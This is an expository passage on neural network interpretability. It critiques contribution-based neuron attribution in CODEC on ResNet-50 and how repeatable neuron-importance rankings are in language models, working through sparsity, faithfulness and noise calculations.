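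The method in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, called CODEC, applies contributions to ResNet-50. Its unit is the channel, a set of neurons that apply the same weights at different positions in the image. CODEC works in four steps:

1. Calculate each neuron's contribution to the highest logit with integrated gradients, using ten steps, and add up the contributions within each channel.
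2. Repeat this for 50,000 ImageNet validation images.
3. Train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each image's list of contributions from a few recurring patterns called modes.
4. Find the modes that appear most consistently with a chosen class, and select the channels with the largest weights in them.

Contributions were sparser than activations at every layer tested, meaning that fewer channels accounted for most of the total. The measure was Hoyer sparsity, which for n values is:

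sparsity = (√n − sum of absolute values / square root of the sum of squares) / (√n − 1)

Sparsity is 0 when all the values are equally large and 1 when only one is nonzero. On the image x, the activations of the small network, (1, 1.5, 0), have a sparsity of 0.47. The contributions to the margin, (4, 0, 0), have a sparsity of 1, but the contributions to the logit of A, (3, 3, 0), have a sparsity of 0.43. Contributions can therefore be more or less sparse than activations, depending on the target. CODEC's standard target is a single logit, so a channel that raises every class's logit equally counts as a contributor.

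The intervention either removed the selected channels or kept only those. Removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on the class "black widow" and left other classes largely unaffected. Across the 1,000 classes, eliminating a class required removing fewer channels with modes built from contributions than with modes built from activations. Better reconstruction is unlikely to explain the difference, since the two kinds of mode accounted for 85% and 84% of the variation in their data. In a vision transformer, another type of image classifier, removal worked less well overall, but contributions still worked better than activations.

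The removal experiments support the claim that contributions are better than activations for finding groups of channels a class depends on. They don't test whether the size of a contribution equals the effect of removing that channel, so they don't establish that a unit's contribution is "a direct causal measure", as the paper describes it.

A neuron's contribution can differ widely from its importance, as in the earlier example with a second hidden layer and a class score S. Integrated gradients gives h1 a contribution of 8 when the hidden activations rise together from zero to their values on x, but 0.74 when the path follows faded copies of the image from a blank baseline. Setting h1 to zero lowers S by 2. All three numbers are correct under their own definitions, so calling a contribution causal doesn't specify which change it describes.

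Keeping only the selected channels produced a network that was accurate only on the chosen class. This does not establish that those channels are sufficient for recognizing the class, because class accuracy counts only images that belong to it. A network that labeled every image "black widow" would score 100% on black widows and 0% on every other class. Measuring how often other images receive the chosen label would show whether the network recognizes the class or gives every image the same label.

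The researchers drew their test images from the same 50,000 they had used to find the modes, so part of the success could reflect peculiarities of those images. They also built the modes from positive contributions alone. The removals therefore provide little evidence about channels that help by lowering a logit, such as those that rule a class out.

### Why one neuron can look like noise when a hundred do not

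Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, tested whether neuron importance is even repeatable. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and about 251,000 neurons, and it solved school mathematics problems by writing out its reasoning. Importance was the rise in the model's prediction error on that reasoning when neurons were removed. Mishra measured it on two separate halves of the problems and compared the rankings:

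| Neurons removed together | Rank correlation between halves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 |
| 3 | −0.366 |
| 30 | 0.367 |
| 100 | 0.781 |

Removing one neuron typically changed the error by 0.000024, while a sham change no larger than a rounding error shifted it by about 0.0001. Most single-neuron effects were therefore too small to measure. The negative figure for groups of three must be mostly chance, because there is no reason for a real ranking to reverse between halves. The positive figure for groups of 30 is equally large, so it is also hard to trust, and only the result for groups of 100 is convincing.

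Mishra attributes the failure to cancellation between neurons. In each of 50 groups of 100 neurons, the measured effects of removing each neuron alone added up to a negative number, but removing the whole group raised the error in 45 cases. Cancellation would make the sum of the single effects small, but the sum was typically about ten times as large as the group's effect. A tiny measurement bias shared by all the single removals could produce the same pattern when 100 effects are added together.

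Arora and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in the verb test on Llama 3.1 8B described earlier, where about 100 neurons were enough to control the choice. They selected neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 others, using two scores based on the margin between the two verbs:

- **Faithfulness:** (margin with only the chosen neurons intact − margin with none intact) / (full margin − margin with none intact)
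- **Completeness:** the same fraction, with only the neurons that were not chosen left intact

Perfect scores are 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. "Completeness" here does not mean that a map's attributions sum to the correct total. In the small network, when removed neurons are set to zero, h1 alone gets perfect scores for the margin on x. Keeping only h1 preserves the margin of 4, and removing h1 reduces it to 0. For the logit of A, the faithfulness of h1 is 3/6 = 0.5.

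Both results can hold partly because they concern different neurons. Mishra's correlation covers neurons in general, most of which have almost no effect, while Arora and colleagues picked those with the highest scores. Suppose 10 of 1,000 neurons matter and take the top ten ranks in the same order on both halves, while the other 990 are ranked at random. The rank correlation would be only about 0.03, even though the important neurons were the same in both halves.

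Mishra's own removal experiments support this explanation. Removing the 1% of neurons with the highest estimated importance raised the prediction error by 0.70, while removing random groups of 1% to 10% raised it by 0.007 to 0.085. So the scores must contain some information about which neurons matter, even if most of their exact order is noise. Mishra also compared individual scores with the measured effects of removing neurons and found a rank correlation of 0.65, which is too low to pass the study's test but far from zero.

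The two experiments also measure different behaviours. The verb test measures one choice between two words in sentences built from templates. Mishra averaged the error over every word of the model's reasoning, which divides a neuron's effect by 500 if it matters greatly for only one word in 500. A single neuron in a big model can have a large, repeatable effect when the behaviour is narrow. Arora and colleagues asked a version of the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" By multiplying one neuron's activation by factors from 0 to 2, they could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

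The verb test removed the hundred neurons as a group, so it doesn't show that each one is necessary or that their order of importance is correct. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) ranked neurons in another language model, Pythia-1b, with two versions of a similar score. One version counted only a neuron's direct effect, and the other also counted its effects through later neurons. The broader ranking differed between the two versions, but the study's conclusion stayed the same.

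Small classifiers may avoid the noise problem because each neuron has a larger effect on the output. In the 20-neuron layer that Meyes and colleagues studied, removing even neuron 6 lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, a net loss of 140 images out of 10,000. If the removal made 200 correct answers wrong and 60 wrong answers right, the standard error of the net loss would be about 16 images, the square root of 260. In a wide layer, removing a neuron might make eight correct answers wrong and three wrong answers right. The net loss of five images would have a standard error of 3.3, making it hard to distinguish from chance.

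Experiments on single weights show the same pattern. Chen and colleagues ranked weights by the effect of removing each one. They consider this ranking most reliable in LeNet, a small early image classifier, because the effects in their larger networks were close to noise. Changing many weights together still had a clear effect. Adding the same small amount to the largest tenth of ResNet-18's weights cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 45 points, compared with 6 points for a random tenth.

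An MNIST classifier with hundreds of neurons per layer could therefore have the same problem as a language model, particularly if the experimenter measures accuracy. The average change in the margin is more sensitive because it registers effects too small to change any answer. To check the results, the experimenter can measure every neuron's effect on each half of the test images and compare the two rankings. If they disagree, the experimenter can look at the strongest neurons separately or remove neurons in larger groups. Agreement shows only that the measurement is repeatable, since removing either neuron of the redundant pair described earlier alone would have zero effect every time.
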